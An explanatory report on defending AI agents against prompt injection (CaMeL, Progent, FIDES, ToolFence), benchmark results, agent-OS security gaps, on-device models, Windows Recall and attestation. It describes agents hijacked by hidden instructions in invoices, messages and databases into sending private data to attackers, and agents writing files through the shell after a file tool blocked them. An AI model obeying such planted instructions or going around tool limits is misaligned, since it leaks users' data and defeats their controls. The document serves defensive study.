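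The hidden line may still lead the model to propose adding the Tax folder, but the model can't add it silently. This partly solves the problem of an agent that writes its own permission request after reading the invoices, because the first policy comes only from the user's words and the user sees any later addition separately. The user can still approve an addition by mistake.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because malicious tool results could cause an update to relax the limits. The solver guards against the second problem only if someone reviews the expansions it finds. Progent also checks only tool calls, so if the hidden line makes the model misstate the total, the email still goes to the right person and Progent lets it through.

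### Keeping the planner away from the invoices

In all the designs so far, the model that chooses the agent's actions also reads the invoices. CaMeL, a 2025 design based on an idea of Willison's, gives those jobs to two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that a planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the outside text. It writes a complete program for the task. A quarantined model reads the outside text when the program calls for it, but has no tools. For the invoices, the program might be:

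```
total = 0
for invoice in list_files("Documents/Invoices"):
    total = total + ask_quarantined_model("Amount due?", invoice)
send_email(to=accountant, body=total)
```

The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model. It can make that model return a false amount, but it can't make the program open the Tax folder or send a second email, because neither step is in the program. Untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

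An attacker can still cause harm if the program takes an important value from the untrusted text. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated smart home. The owner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker put a different ID in the message, and CaMeL's program let the wrong person in. The same thing could happen if the user asked the agent to email the total to the address on the latest invoice.

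CaMeL can also apply rules to the data. Its interpreter, which runs the program, tracks where each value came from, so it could refuse to send anything derived from private files to anyone who isn't allowed to read those files. Someone has to write these rules, because separating the two models doesn't provide them.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which combines the separation with labels. FIDES hides untrusted results from the planning model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this keeps the planner's label clean. The agent can then take actions that the integrity rule would otherwise forbid.

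CaMeL's protection can fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A hidden instruction in a database passed safely through two of them as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass outside data separately from instructions.

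### How well do the defences work?

Most of these systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary work with email, bank accounts, Slack messages and travel bookings while attackers plant instructions in what it reads. Each arrow in the table points from the unprotected agent's result to the protected agent's result.

| Defence | Attack success on AgentDojo | Tasks completed without an attack | Other cost |
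|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as tested by Li, Cao and Xiao | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% | 12.95 times the running time |
| ToolFence | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 1.63 times the running time |
| Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | Approval for 6% of policy updates |
| SEAgent | 39.1% → 0% | 73.0% → 68.3% correct, on a different benchmark | About three times the running time on one-tool tasks |

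The rows aren't fully comparable because the CaMeL and ToolFence results come from Qwen3-max and the Progent results from the older GPT-4o. Progent's figure is also pessimistic because Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded.

SEAgent's result of zero calls for more caution because Ji and colleagues wrote a rule specifically about sending personal data by email, which is how the attacker steals data in InjecAgent, the other benchmark they used for attacks. They measured ordinary performance on API-Bank, which contains no attacks. In a simpler version of that test, with its memory component off, SEAgent was about as accurate and fast as the unprotected agent.

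Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion on a benchmark of industrial tasks by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. Even so, 13 points is a large loss if the agent would seldom have been attacked.

The strongest models also resist most of the benchmark's attacks without added protection. In the same study's multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because in other tests attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model.

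Newer attacks support that warning. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks instead of reusing a fixed set. None of the fixed attacks worked against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter that looks for injections, but 8.2% of the generated ones did. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defenses on newly generated cases. CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspicious text, let 7.5% of the attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks.

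The filter's protection, however, depends heavily on the attack. Li, Cao and Xiao also used AgentLAB, which spreads an attack over several records that the agent reads during a long task. With Qwen3-max, 60.3% of those attacks got past PromptArmor, 35.2% got past CaMeL and 29.4% got past ToolFence. None of these systems is yet safe enough to trust with unsupervised access to a person's tax records and email.

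The user's wording also affects whether an attack succeeds. In AutoDojo's banking tests with an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. A defence can check the agent's actions against a specific request such as "Email the total to my accountant", but "Deal with my invoices" could cover almost anything an attacker might ask for.

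### What current agents have

Two 2026 studies compare agents with operating systems and show that the products people use had little of this protection. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, mostly with the recommended settings. They ran each agent in its own virtual machine and watched from the kernel for the harmful event, such as a change to a protected file. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

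OpenClaw failed against all 16 attacks and NemoClaw against 11. IronClaw and Nanobot each failed against seven, though four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features. Two attacks worked on all four agents. One read another user's data. The other made the agent send messages to people it had no reason to contact, which is how the tax records leak in the invoice example.

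Nanobot's sandbox stopped all five attacks on the agent's own files, settings and credentials, but the unauthorised messages still went out. Pirch and colleagues also found that all four agents put the output of every tool into one shared text, so a malicious result from one tool can influence how the agent uses the next.

The researchers tested only some direct attacks, so an agent that passed might still be unsafe. They used an open-weight Qwen model for the main tests, then repeated them on IronClaw with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5. Those models also carried out most of the attacks, which suggests that the weakness was mainly in the agents' design.

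*Ring-0 by Default*, the study that looked for textbook operating-system mechanisms inside agents, covers 116 of them in 19 subsystems, such as files, memory, networking and identity. Li and colleagues gave each mechanism a verdict:

| Verdict | Number | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | Works much as it does in an operating system | Reading files |
| Degraded | 26 | Exists, but relies on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | A folder limit in the file tool that shell commands ignore |
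| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | 14 | Exists, but behaves differently | An activity log that the agent can rewrite |

They also marked nine mechanisms as novel, such as the handling of tokens, the units of text that an agent consumes as a resource and pays for. The counts for the four verdicts in the table already add up to 116, so they apparently include these nine.

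Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict, because the system looks protected. Suppose a coding agent's file tool refuses to open the Tax folder. The user may reasonably think the folder is safe, but the agent can still read it with a shell command.

Most of the verdicts are judgements based on documentation and design. The researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and changed two verdicts from missing to degraded. When a file tool blocked a write, the agent could still write the file through the shell. All three programs also accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a message from the user, so an attacker who can edit the saved conversation can give the agent instructions without a poisoned invoice. The tests checked whether a boundary existed, and the study doesn't report how often attacks succeed.

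### Where should the checks run?

Both studies conclude that the checks belong outside the model, because the model may follow an attacker's text in the prompt instead of a rule written there. The checks could run in the agent's own program, in an operating-system service, or in the kernel, and researchers disagree about which is best.

In the invoice example, the kernel can detect a process opening a tax file and connecting to a mail provider, but it can't identify the recipient because the program encrypts the connection. A system service that sends email for the agent can read the recipient and the attachment. It can't determine whether the user wanted to send them, because only the agent's program has the user's request.

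This is the main argument for putting the checks in the agent's program, or right next to it, as CaMeL, Progent and ToolFence do. Developers can also add these checks without waiting for Apple or Microsoft. But an attacker who takes over the program itself, perhaps through a bug like the one in ChatGPT's Mac app, can skip them. Santos-Grueiro says Portico isn't meant to stop this kind of attack.

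*AgenticOS* instead assumes that the attacker can already run any code inside the agent. Before starting, the agent must submit a manifest listing the files, sites and outputs the task needs. The operating system then allows it only the operations that match the manifest and keeps passwords and keys out of its reach. A compromised agent could not open the Tax folder or connect directly to a mail provider.

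The proposal depends, however, on the manifest coming from a trusted source. If a compromised agent writes it, the operating system will enforce the attacker's list. Moving the checks into the operating system protects them from tampering but doesn't give it a way to determine what the user wanted.

In Flowsh, the agent's program tracks what the model has read, while the kernel monitor and the proxy observe what each command does. This prevents a malicious command from hiding its effects, but Flowsh still relies on the agent's program to report the model's label correctly.

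In a stronger arrangement, a system service would take the request directly from the user, before the agent has read anything, and derive the permissions from it. The service could check the recipient of each email, and the kernel could enforce the folder limits. Even a completely compromised agent would then be unable to send the tax records to a stranger. However, the platform owner's software would see every request a user makes of any company's agent, and would decide what each one allows.

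## How does an operating system provide a built-in model to apps?

Google, Apple and Microsoft build small language models into their operating systems. Apps use them to summarise messages, correct spelling or describe photos, so a user's text can reach the platform owner's software even when no agent is involved. Because the model runs on the device, the text doesn't have to go to a server. Its privacy still depends on the app that supplied it and on what the device keeps afterwards.

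### Why apps share one model

The main reason is size. A model's weights, also called parameters, take up this much space:

```
bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8
```

The smaller of Apple's two on-device models has 3 billion weights. Developers often compress weights to about four bits each so that a model fits on a phone, and at that size 3 billion weights take up 1.5 gigabytes. If five apps each had their own copy, they would need 7.5 gigabytes in total, while one shared copy takes up 1.5 gigabytes however many apps use it. Running the model takes some extra memory for the text it is processing.

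Size also limits speed. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read from memory all the weights it uses. On a phone, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it sets a rough upper limit:

```
tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token
```

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. The figures in the table are based on an assumed bandwidth of 60 gigabytes per second and an assumed four bits per weight.

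| Model | Space for weights | Read for each token | Upper limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, all used | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 40 tokens per second |
| 20 billion weights, all used | 10 GB | 10 GB | 6 tokens per second |
| 20 billion weights, 1 to 4 billion used at a time | 10 GB | 0.5 to 2 GB | 30 to 120 tokens per second |

The last row matches the design of Apple's larger on-device model. It can generate text about as fast as a much smaller model, but its weights would take up ten gigabytes, more than the total memory of many phones. Real speeds are lower than these limits, partly because the processor also has to read stored information about the earlier text, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

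If two apps ran their own models at once, they would share the bandwidth and each would slow down. A system service can schedule their requests instead. On Android, that service is AICore, which runs Google's Gemini Nano model. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Google staff said that AICore gives top priority to the app the user is actively using and can attribute battery use to the app that caused it.

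Developers don't have to distribute or update a shared model, but they also can't choose its version. A prompt that works well on one phone may work less well on another, or after an update. Apple lets developers adapt its model with small add-ons called adapters, and its licence requires them to keep each adapter compatible with the current model. If they don't, their app may stop working with the latest version of the operating system, according to Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*.

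### A request on Android

Suppose a user taps "Summarise" in a group chat with forty unread messages. The messaging app sends the messages to one of Google's ML Kit GenAI APIs, which are ready-made functions for developers, and the function passes them to AICore. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists functions for summarising, proofreading, rewriting, describing images and transcribing speech, as well as one that accepts any prompt.

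AICore checks the messages against its safety filters and then runs Gemini Nano. It may add a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adapts the model to a particular task. The filters also check the summary before AICore returns it to the app. Google engineers Zhang and Couque (2024) describe these filters as a final safeguard in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, since Google also trains the model and the extra weights to avoid harmful output.

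The filters are meant to catch unsafe content, so they could easily miss a prompt injection. If one of the forty messages contains an instruction to report that Friday's meeting has moved to Tuesday, both the instruction and the false summary look like ordinary text. The damage is limited if the app only displays the summary, but greater if the app uses it to change the user's calendar.

### Private Compute Core

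Google designed AICore to follow the rules of Private Compute Core, a protected part of Android for features that process sensitive data such as conversations or nearby sounds. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes how these rules apply to AICore.

AICore can connect to only a few other system packages, and Google can change the list only through a full Android update. AICore also has no direct internet access, so it sends requests for model downloads through a separate program called Private Compute Services. A bug in AICore would therefore not by itself let an attacker send the user's messages to a server.

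The service processes requests from one app at a time, and Google says the service doesn't store the text it receives or its replies. One app therefore shouldn't be able to retrieve another's text from the model they share.

For some features, Private Compute Core can hide data even from the app that offers the feature. Zhang and Couque give the example of a keyboard that suggests replies. On its own, the keyboard app would have to read the conversation. Instead, code inside the protected area reads the conversation and gets suggestions from Gemini Nano, so the keyboard app doesn't need direct access to the messages.

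The group chat summary doesn't have this protection. The messaging app already has the forty messages and receives the summary, and it can upload both if it has network access. AICore prevents other apps from seeing the request, but it can't control what the messaging app does with its own data.

Outsiders can check part of this design. Google (2022) published the code of Private Compute Services and invited people to inspect the rules for data leaving the protected area. However, the features inside that area can be closed source, and Google can update them. Researchers can read the code that handles network traffic, but they mostly have to trust Google's claim that AICore deletes each request. They also need evidence that a particular phone is running the published code, which attestation is meant to provide.

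### Which apps and phones can use Gemini Nano

Google limits how much each app can use the model. An app that sends too many requests in a short time gets a "busy" error and has to try again later. A separate limit over longer periods, such as a day, protects the battery.

The app also has to be the one on the user's screen. Android normally lets some apps keep working in the background if they show a notification, but AICore rejects requests from those apps too. This makes Gemini Nano a poor fit for agents. If an agent app used these functions to total a folder of invoices, it would get an error as soon as the user switched to another app.

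Google's list of supported devices includes phones or tablets from 13 brands, mostly recent and expensive models. Support also varies by function. For example, Samsung's Galaxy S25 is listed for summarising but not for free-form prompts, while the Galaxy S26 is listed for both. Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones run different versions of Gemini Nano.

Google also excludes phones with an unlocked bootloader, even if they have the right hardware. The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system, and phone makers normally lock it so that it starts only software they have approved. Some owners unlock it to install a different version of Android or to gain root access (full administrator control). According to Google's documentation for the summarising function, quoted by Android Authority, the function doesn't support these phones.

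Developers can fill these gaps with a server. Google offers a hybrid service that sends a request to a larger Gemini model in the cloud when Gemini Nano isn't available. If the messaging app uses this service, its "Summarise" button could process the chat locally on a Galaxy S26 but send it to Google's servers from an older phone, and users couldn't tell which happened from the button alone.

### Apple's rules and filters

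Apple gives apps access to its models through the Foundation Models framework. Apps can use the on-device model only on supported devices where the user has turned on Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features.

Apple's licence requires developers to follow its acceptable use rules and maintain "reasonable guardrails" to support them. Apple's business agreement, Apple (2025), applies the same rules to adapters, so developers can't avoid them by fine-tuning the model. Google also has its own terms for the ML Kit functions and makes developers solely responsible for the safety of how their apps use them, even though every request passes through Google's filters.

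Apple's framework also has built-in guardrails, which sometimes block harmless requests. For instance, a user who asks for a summary of a crime report might get an error because the report describes violence. *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), an Apple talk for developers, says that Apple reduced these mistakes in iOS 26.4 and was making further improvements in iOS 27.

macOS 27 also lets people use the models from Terminal with a command called fm. Apple's engineers showed it naming a photo from its contents, and suggested using it in scripts that summarise documents. It is less clear what other developers may build on it. In the Apple forum thread *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer quoted a legal notice that bans programmatic use of Apple's models "except as expressly permitted". The developer wanted to know whether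 an app for the public could use a feature of fm that makes the model available to other programs on the same Mac. The feature exists for programs to use, so the question was a reasonable one.

### When an Apple app uses a server

In another forum thread, *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models*, a developer who needed the answer for a company security review asked whether the framework ever sent data to Private Cloud Compute, the servers on which Apple runs larger models. An Apple employee replied that it never did, and that Apple counted how often an app called the model but didn't log inputs or outputs.

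Since June 2026, Apple's framework has let developers choose other models. An app with the right entitlement can use Private Cloud Compute. This is free for developers in Apple's small business programme whose apps have had fewer than two million first-time downloads, according to Apple (2026). Developers can also connect to outside models such as Claude and Gemini.

In an example from Apple's talk, a craft app uses the on-device model to examine photos of the user's origami. When the user wants ideas for new projects, the app switches to a larger model on Private Cloud Compute, which receives the full conversation so far. The speakers advise developers to consider "privacy boundaries" when switching models.

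Apple says it never stores prompts sent to Private Cloud Compute and lets independent researchers verify this. Even so, a company reviewing an app now has to find out which models the developer chose, because using the framework no longer means that the data stays on the device.

Users may notice the difference when they reach a limit. In September 2026, 9to5Mac reported that Apple planned to limit the use of features that rely on servers, including those in other developers' apps that use Private Cloud Compute. Subscribers to Apple's paid iCloud+ service get higher limits.

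### Windows' built-in model

In 2024, Microsoft announced Phi Silica, a small language model for Windows PCs with a fast neural processor. By 2025, apps could use it through the Windows AI APIs, though developers needed an unlock token from Microsoft. Content filters checked prompts and replies, and developers could adjust how strict the filters were. Microsoft also added a page to Windows' privacy settings that showed which apps had recently used its built-in generative models and let users control each app's access.

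A much larger dispute concerned Recall, Microsoft's own feature for finding things the user has seen on the PC. It runs on computers sold as "Copilot+ PCs", a brand that Microsoft and its partners are phasing out, according to Giret (2026), in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand*.

### What went wrong with Recall in 2024

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024. The feature took a screenshot every few seconds, extracted the text on the PC and saved it in a searchable database. A user could search for a half-remembered web page or message by describing it. Microsoft presented local storage as a protection.

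The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that the Recall database was plain text in the user's own folder. Under the traditional desktop rules, any program running under the user's account could open it without administrator access. Tsai's *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall* records that Microsoft had told journalists a hacker couldn't take Recall data remotely, but Beaumont had already automated the theft.

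Willison (2024) pointed out in *1st June 2024* that malware could now target a single file containing huge amounts of valuable information. Criminals already used malware called infostealers to copy saved passwords. Beaumont estimated that with Recall they could also take what the user had read and typed over the past three months. Beaumont also quoted Microsoft's guidance that Recall wouldn't hide passwords or financial account numbers.

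Recall processed data locally, as Microsoft had promised, but this did not protect against these thefts because Recall stored a new record of the user's activity where ordinary malware could read it. Microsoft withdrew the feature before its planned release.

### How Microsoft redesigned it

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new version of Recall. It is off unless the user turns it on, and users can remove it from Windows. Most of the changes affect how Windows stores snapshots and who can open them.

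Windows now encrypts each snapshot with a separate key. It protects the keys with the Trusted Platform Module, a security component in the PC, and ties them to the user's sign-in. Only code inside an enclave, a type of trusted execution environment, can use the keys. The hypervisor isolates the enclave's memory from the rest of Windows, including the kernel. Malware that copies the database gets encrypted data, even if it has administrator access.

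To search, the user confirms their identity with Windows Hello, normally with a face or fingerprint. The enclave then decrypts the necessary data, runs the search and releases the results to the Recall app. The user's authorization expires after a time, and Windows limits repeated requests so that malware can't quickly copy everything.

Recall also saves less than before. By default, a filter tries to keep passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers out of snapshots. Users can exclude apps and websites, set how long Recall keeps snapshots, and delete saved snapshots. Recall never saves private browsing windows in supported browsers. An icon shows when Recall is saving snapshots and lets users pause Recall.

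Microsoft had the new design tested by its own security team and an outside company. The design was a large improvement because an infostealer could no longer just copy one readable file.

### What a researcher found in 2026

The Recall app still has to show the results, and it runs outside the enclave. Security researcher Alexander Hagenah built a tool that exploits this. It can wait for the user to open Recall and authenticate, or prompt them to, and then read the data that Windows has decrypted for display. According to Windows Central, this data can remain available long after the user has stopped using Recall. The tool could also obtain the latest snapshots and delete the whole database without authentication.

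Hagenah reported this to Microsoft in March 2026, and in April Microsoft decided that it wasn't a vulnerability. In a statement published by PC Gamer, the company said that the access was consistent with Recall's intended protections and didn't bypass a security boundary. It also said that time limits and caps on repeated queries reduced the possible harm.

Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sides with Microsoft. Hagenah agrees that the enclave is "rock solid". On Windows, a program the user runs can generally access what the user's other programs display. Malware that can read the Recall window could also take its own screenshots.

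But malware that takes its own screenshots can capture only what appears after it arrives, while Recall may give it access to things the user viewed weeks earlier. Microsoft also said in 2024 that the time limits would restrict malware trying to "ride along" when a user authenticated, and Hagenah's tool rides along in this way. Microsoft may be right that this isn't a flaw by its own definition, but it is still a risk to consider when deciding whether to turn Recall on.

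Fixing it would be difficult. The enclave can protect data while it is stored and searched, but the user eventually has to see it, and Windows doesn't isolate ordinary desktop programs from each other the way phones do.

### Why Signal blocks Recall

Signal, a private messaging app, lets users set messages to disappear. If Recall has taken a screenshot of a message, a copy can remain after Signal deletes the original.

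In May 2025, Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows 11 app by default. Its support page, *Screen Security*, gives Microsoft's Recall feature as the reason. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Microsoft hadn't given developers a specific way to exclude their apps from Recall. Signal instead used a setting designed to stop people from copying films, which makes its window appear blank in any screenshot.

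The block can also interfere with screen readers and magnifiers, so Signal lets users turn it off after a warning. People with visual impairments may have to choose between reading their messages and keeping them out of Recall. They wouldn't face this choice if apps could block only Recall. Microsoft already excludes private browser windows from Recall, and Signal argues that private messages deserve at least as much care.

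Signal's setting protects only the computer it is on. As with ChatGPT's Messages plugin, the other person in a conversation can still expose both sides of it, here by turning off the setting on their own computer and using Recall.

Microsoft is also testing a more limited app called Context Vault, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* (October 2026). It takes no automatic screenshots and searches only material that users add themselves. Users have to install it from the Microsoft Store. It would be less useful for finding something the user hadn't thought to save, but thieves would also find less in it.

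### What "the data stays on the device" means

A company that makes this promise is usually describing where the model runs. If the promise is true, the model's provider has no copy of the text for its staff to read, hackers to steal or a court to demand. The user also doesn't have to trust the provider's policy on keeping data or using it to train future models. These benefits matter for something as private as a group chat.

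The promise doesn't cover what else happens to the text. For example, an agent with a local model can still be tricked into emailing the text to a stranger. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) examined the public documentation for AICore, Recall, Apple's on-device model and Private Cloud Compute, and rated each from 0 to 3 on several kinds of privacy control. All four scored 1 for limiting data to what a task needs, because the documents described broad limits, such as which app could make a request, but no limits for individual tasks. Chung and Badhe couldn't tell from the documents whether users would get adequate notice when data went to another tool or server.

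Both researchers work at Google. They didn't test any devices, so the scores measure what companies have documented more than how well the systems protect people. The study is most useful for showing how much "local" systems can differ. AICore and Recall both scored 2 for their handling of stored data, but AICore keeps no requests, according to its documentation, while Recall is designed to keep snapshots. A local system that keeps a record needs much stronger protection than one that doesn't.

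Deletion is also more complicated when a system keeps a record. Recall makes a searchable index from each snapshot, and the index can also reveal private information. Chung and Badhe want evidence that deleting a snapshot also removes its extracted text, index entries and any backup copies.

Some people have more to fear from someone with access to their device than from a distant company. Chung and Badhe mention survivors of abuse who share a device, employees whose work computers are managed by their employer, and journalists who might have to hand over their records. A searchable history could put them at greater risk even if it never leaves the device.

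## What does attestation prove, and to whom?

A phone can send an attestation to a bank, or a server can send one to a phone before the phone gives it a private message to summarise. The steps are much the same, but the user has to provide the evidence in the first case and receives it in the second.

### How a machine shows what it is running

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a phone is running approved system software. The bank can't rely on the software's own report, because altered software could send a false one. The evidence has to come from hardware that the software can't control.

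That hardware holds a secret key that no program can read, and it can sign messages with that key. The manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine device.

When the machine starts, each stage of its software measures the next one before running it. To measure a program is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte of the program. The first stage is usually fixed in the hardware, so an attacker can't easily replace it. On a PC, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which also protects Recall's keys, combines the hashes in a register:

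```
register = 0
register = hash(register, hash(boot program))
register = hash(register, hash(kernel))
register = hash(register, hash(system software))
```

Software can add to this register but can't set it to a value of its choice. The boot program's hash is in the register before the program runs, so a program that has been tampered with can't remove the record.

The bank and the device then go through five steps:

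1. The bank sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
2. The device's hardware signs a report containing the challenge and the measurements.
3. The bank checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the device's key up to a root key that the bank already trusts.
4. It checks that the report contains the right challenge. Otherwise, an attacker could replay a report that the device made before the tampering.
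5. It compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

If everything matches, the bank has evidence that a genuine device started with approved software. The strength of this evidence depends on the hardware's design, how current the approved list is, and trust in the hardware vendor, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes attestation for AI systems that score grant applications.

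An attestation report identifies the software but doesn't show that it behaves well. If an attacker exploits a bug in an approved operating system after it starts, the start-up measurements stay the same. A hash can identify a model's weights too, but a model with the right weights can still follow instructions hidden in an invoice. "Approved" means only that someone put the hash on a list, so the value of approval depends largely on who keeps the list.

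### When a phone proves itself to a service

Android's version of this is key attestation. An app has the phone's hardware create a new key and return a certificate for it. According to GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*, the certificate includes the key that verified the operating system at start-up, the date of its security updates, and the identity of the app. When the app later signs a message with the new key, the bank can tell that the message came from its own unmodified app on that system. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, because a thief who extracted a key from one phone could otherwise use it to forge reports.

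Developers can also let Google do the checking through the Play Integrity API, which returns a verdict on the phone. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three levels:

| Verdict | What the phone needs |
|---|---|
| Basic | To be a physical Android device with key attestation. The owner may have unlocked the bootloader or gained root access. |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a certified operating system from the manufacturer |
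| Strong | The same, plus security updates within the last year |

Google added the update requirement in May 2025 and estimated that it would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%. That suggests many phones had been getting this top rating despite having had no security update in the past year.

With Apple's App Attest, an iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, creates a key for one app, and Apple certifies the key. The app's server can then check that requests come from a genuine copy of the app on Apple hardware. On a PC, an employer can use the TPM to check that a laptop started with approved software before letting it connect to company files. A model maker could make a similar check before releasing the key to an encrypted model.

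Play Integrity can also affect people who use agents. According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, developers can opt in to a verdict on whether other running apps could capture the screen. Google (2024) presents this as protection against scams and says it also covers apps that can control the device. An agent that automates the screen needs to capture it and control the device, so a bank that acts on this verdict could turn away a customer for using one.

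### Why GrapheneOS fails the check

GrapheneOS is a version of Android for Google's Pixel phones, with added security and privacy protections. Users can relock the bootloader after installing it, and the phone then verifies at each start that it is running software signed by the GrapheneOS project. The phone still fails Play Integrity's device check because the check requires a certified system from the manufacturer.

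A phone that hasn't had a security update for years can pass the same check, since only the strong verdict depends on updates. GrapheneOS, by contrast, lists keys only for phones that still get proper security updates. This shows that the device verdict measures certification more than security. It doesn't prove the project's claim, quoted in Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026), that its system is "far more secure than anything they permit".

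The GrapheneOS project argues that apps that reject its operating system are enforcing Google's business interests, because the real obstacle is that the project doesn't license Google's apps and services. Google Play has special privileges on a standard Android phone, but GrapheneOS runs it as an ordinary sandboxed app. *Graphene OS*, a review by the Linux news site LWN, found that Google Play worked without problems this way.

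In May 2026 the project extended its complaint to Apple's App Attest and to reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used test for telling people from bots. The project said reCAPTCHA sometimes makes people scan a code with a certified phone before they can use a website, which could also affect people on Windows and Linux computers. Neither Google nor Apple had replied publicly when Android Authority reported this.

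Services that fight fraud have a reasonable case for the checks. Criminals run modified apps and large numbers of simulated phones, and a bank can't examine every operating system its customers might install. Certified phones have passed hundreds of Google's compatibility tests. Google has suggested that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use, though that figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from excluding systems such as GrapheneOS.

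Google points out that Play Integrity only provides signals and that developers decide whether to block anyone. But Google defines the signals, and none of the three verdicts means "a secure system from another maker". A developer who requires the device verdict therefore rejects GrapheneOS, perhaps without knowing that it exists.

### What services could accept instead

GrapheneOS wants developers to use key attestation directly. A bank's server, for example, would check that the phone had verified its operating system, then look for the key the phone used in a list that GrapheneOS publishes. Google confirms that any Android developer can use key attestation. But the bank would have to keep its own list of keys up to date and decide which alternative systems to include.

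Google would still have a role, because the certificates normally lead back to its root key. Services could reduce that dependence by accepting several roots of trust, so that other organisations could certify devices too. The European project Unified Attestation offers one alternative to Google's checks. According to PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026), GrapheneOS opposes the project because phone vendors manage the list it relies on, and GrapheneOS believes companies that sell phones shouldn't decide which operating systems can run apps. More roots of trust will help alternative systems only if those systems can get onto the lists on fair terms.

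A service can also respond to a failed check without refusing the customer. Google itself suggests asking for extra verification on less trusted devices. A bank could let a GrapheneOS user log in after a second check and lower that user's transfer limit.

Attestation can also reduce users' privacy. Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026) warn in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* of "coercive uses", in which a service demands more than a device would otherwise disclose, such as a stable identifier. Services that receive the same identifier can work out that they share a customer.

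### When a server proves itself to a phone

Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for requests too demanding for the model on a user's device. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 account of the design, explains that a server has to read an email to summarise it, so the email can't stay encrypted throughout. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are too slow for large models, according to *PCC*, a review of the announcement by the security firm Trail of Bits.

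Apple therefore set five requirements. The servers must use the data only to answer the request and then delete it. Technical measures rather than promises must enforce this. Apple's staff must have no special access, even in an emergency. An attacker must not be able to target a particular person. Outside researchers must be able to verify all of this.

The original PCC servers use Apple's chips and a cut-down operating system derived from iOS and macOS. They have no remote login or general logging, and they can't load new code once running. Each restart creates a new random key for the server's storage and discards the old one, so data left on the disk becomes unreadable.

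Suppose an iPhone user asks for a summary of a long email. The phone first gets access tokens from Apple, which signs them without seeing them and so can't later match a token to a user. The phone then connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A load balancer, which can't identify the user, suggests a small group of servers.

Before sending the email, the phone checks the attestation of those servers. It accepts only servers whose measurements match a release in a public log, and it encrypts the request so that only they can read it. One server decrypts the email, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. An attacker who took over one server would see only a small share of requests and couldn't route a chosen person's email to it.

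The log makes it risky, but not impossible, for Apple to break its promises. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can remove an entry without detection. If Apple wanted to run a version of the software that secretly copied emails, it would have to list that version's measurements in the log, or phones would not use it. Apple then has up to 90 days to publish the software, so researchers might find a problem only after users had relied on it for weeks.

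Trail of Bits thought the security design was excellent but pointed out that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple also signs the servers' software and writes the code that the phone uses to check the servers. An independent observer monitors the inspection of new servers, but users still have to trust Apple not to forge the evidence.

### What outside researchers could verify

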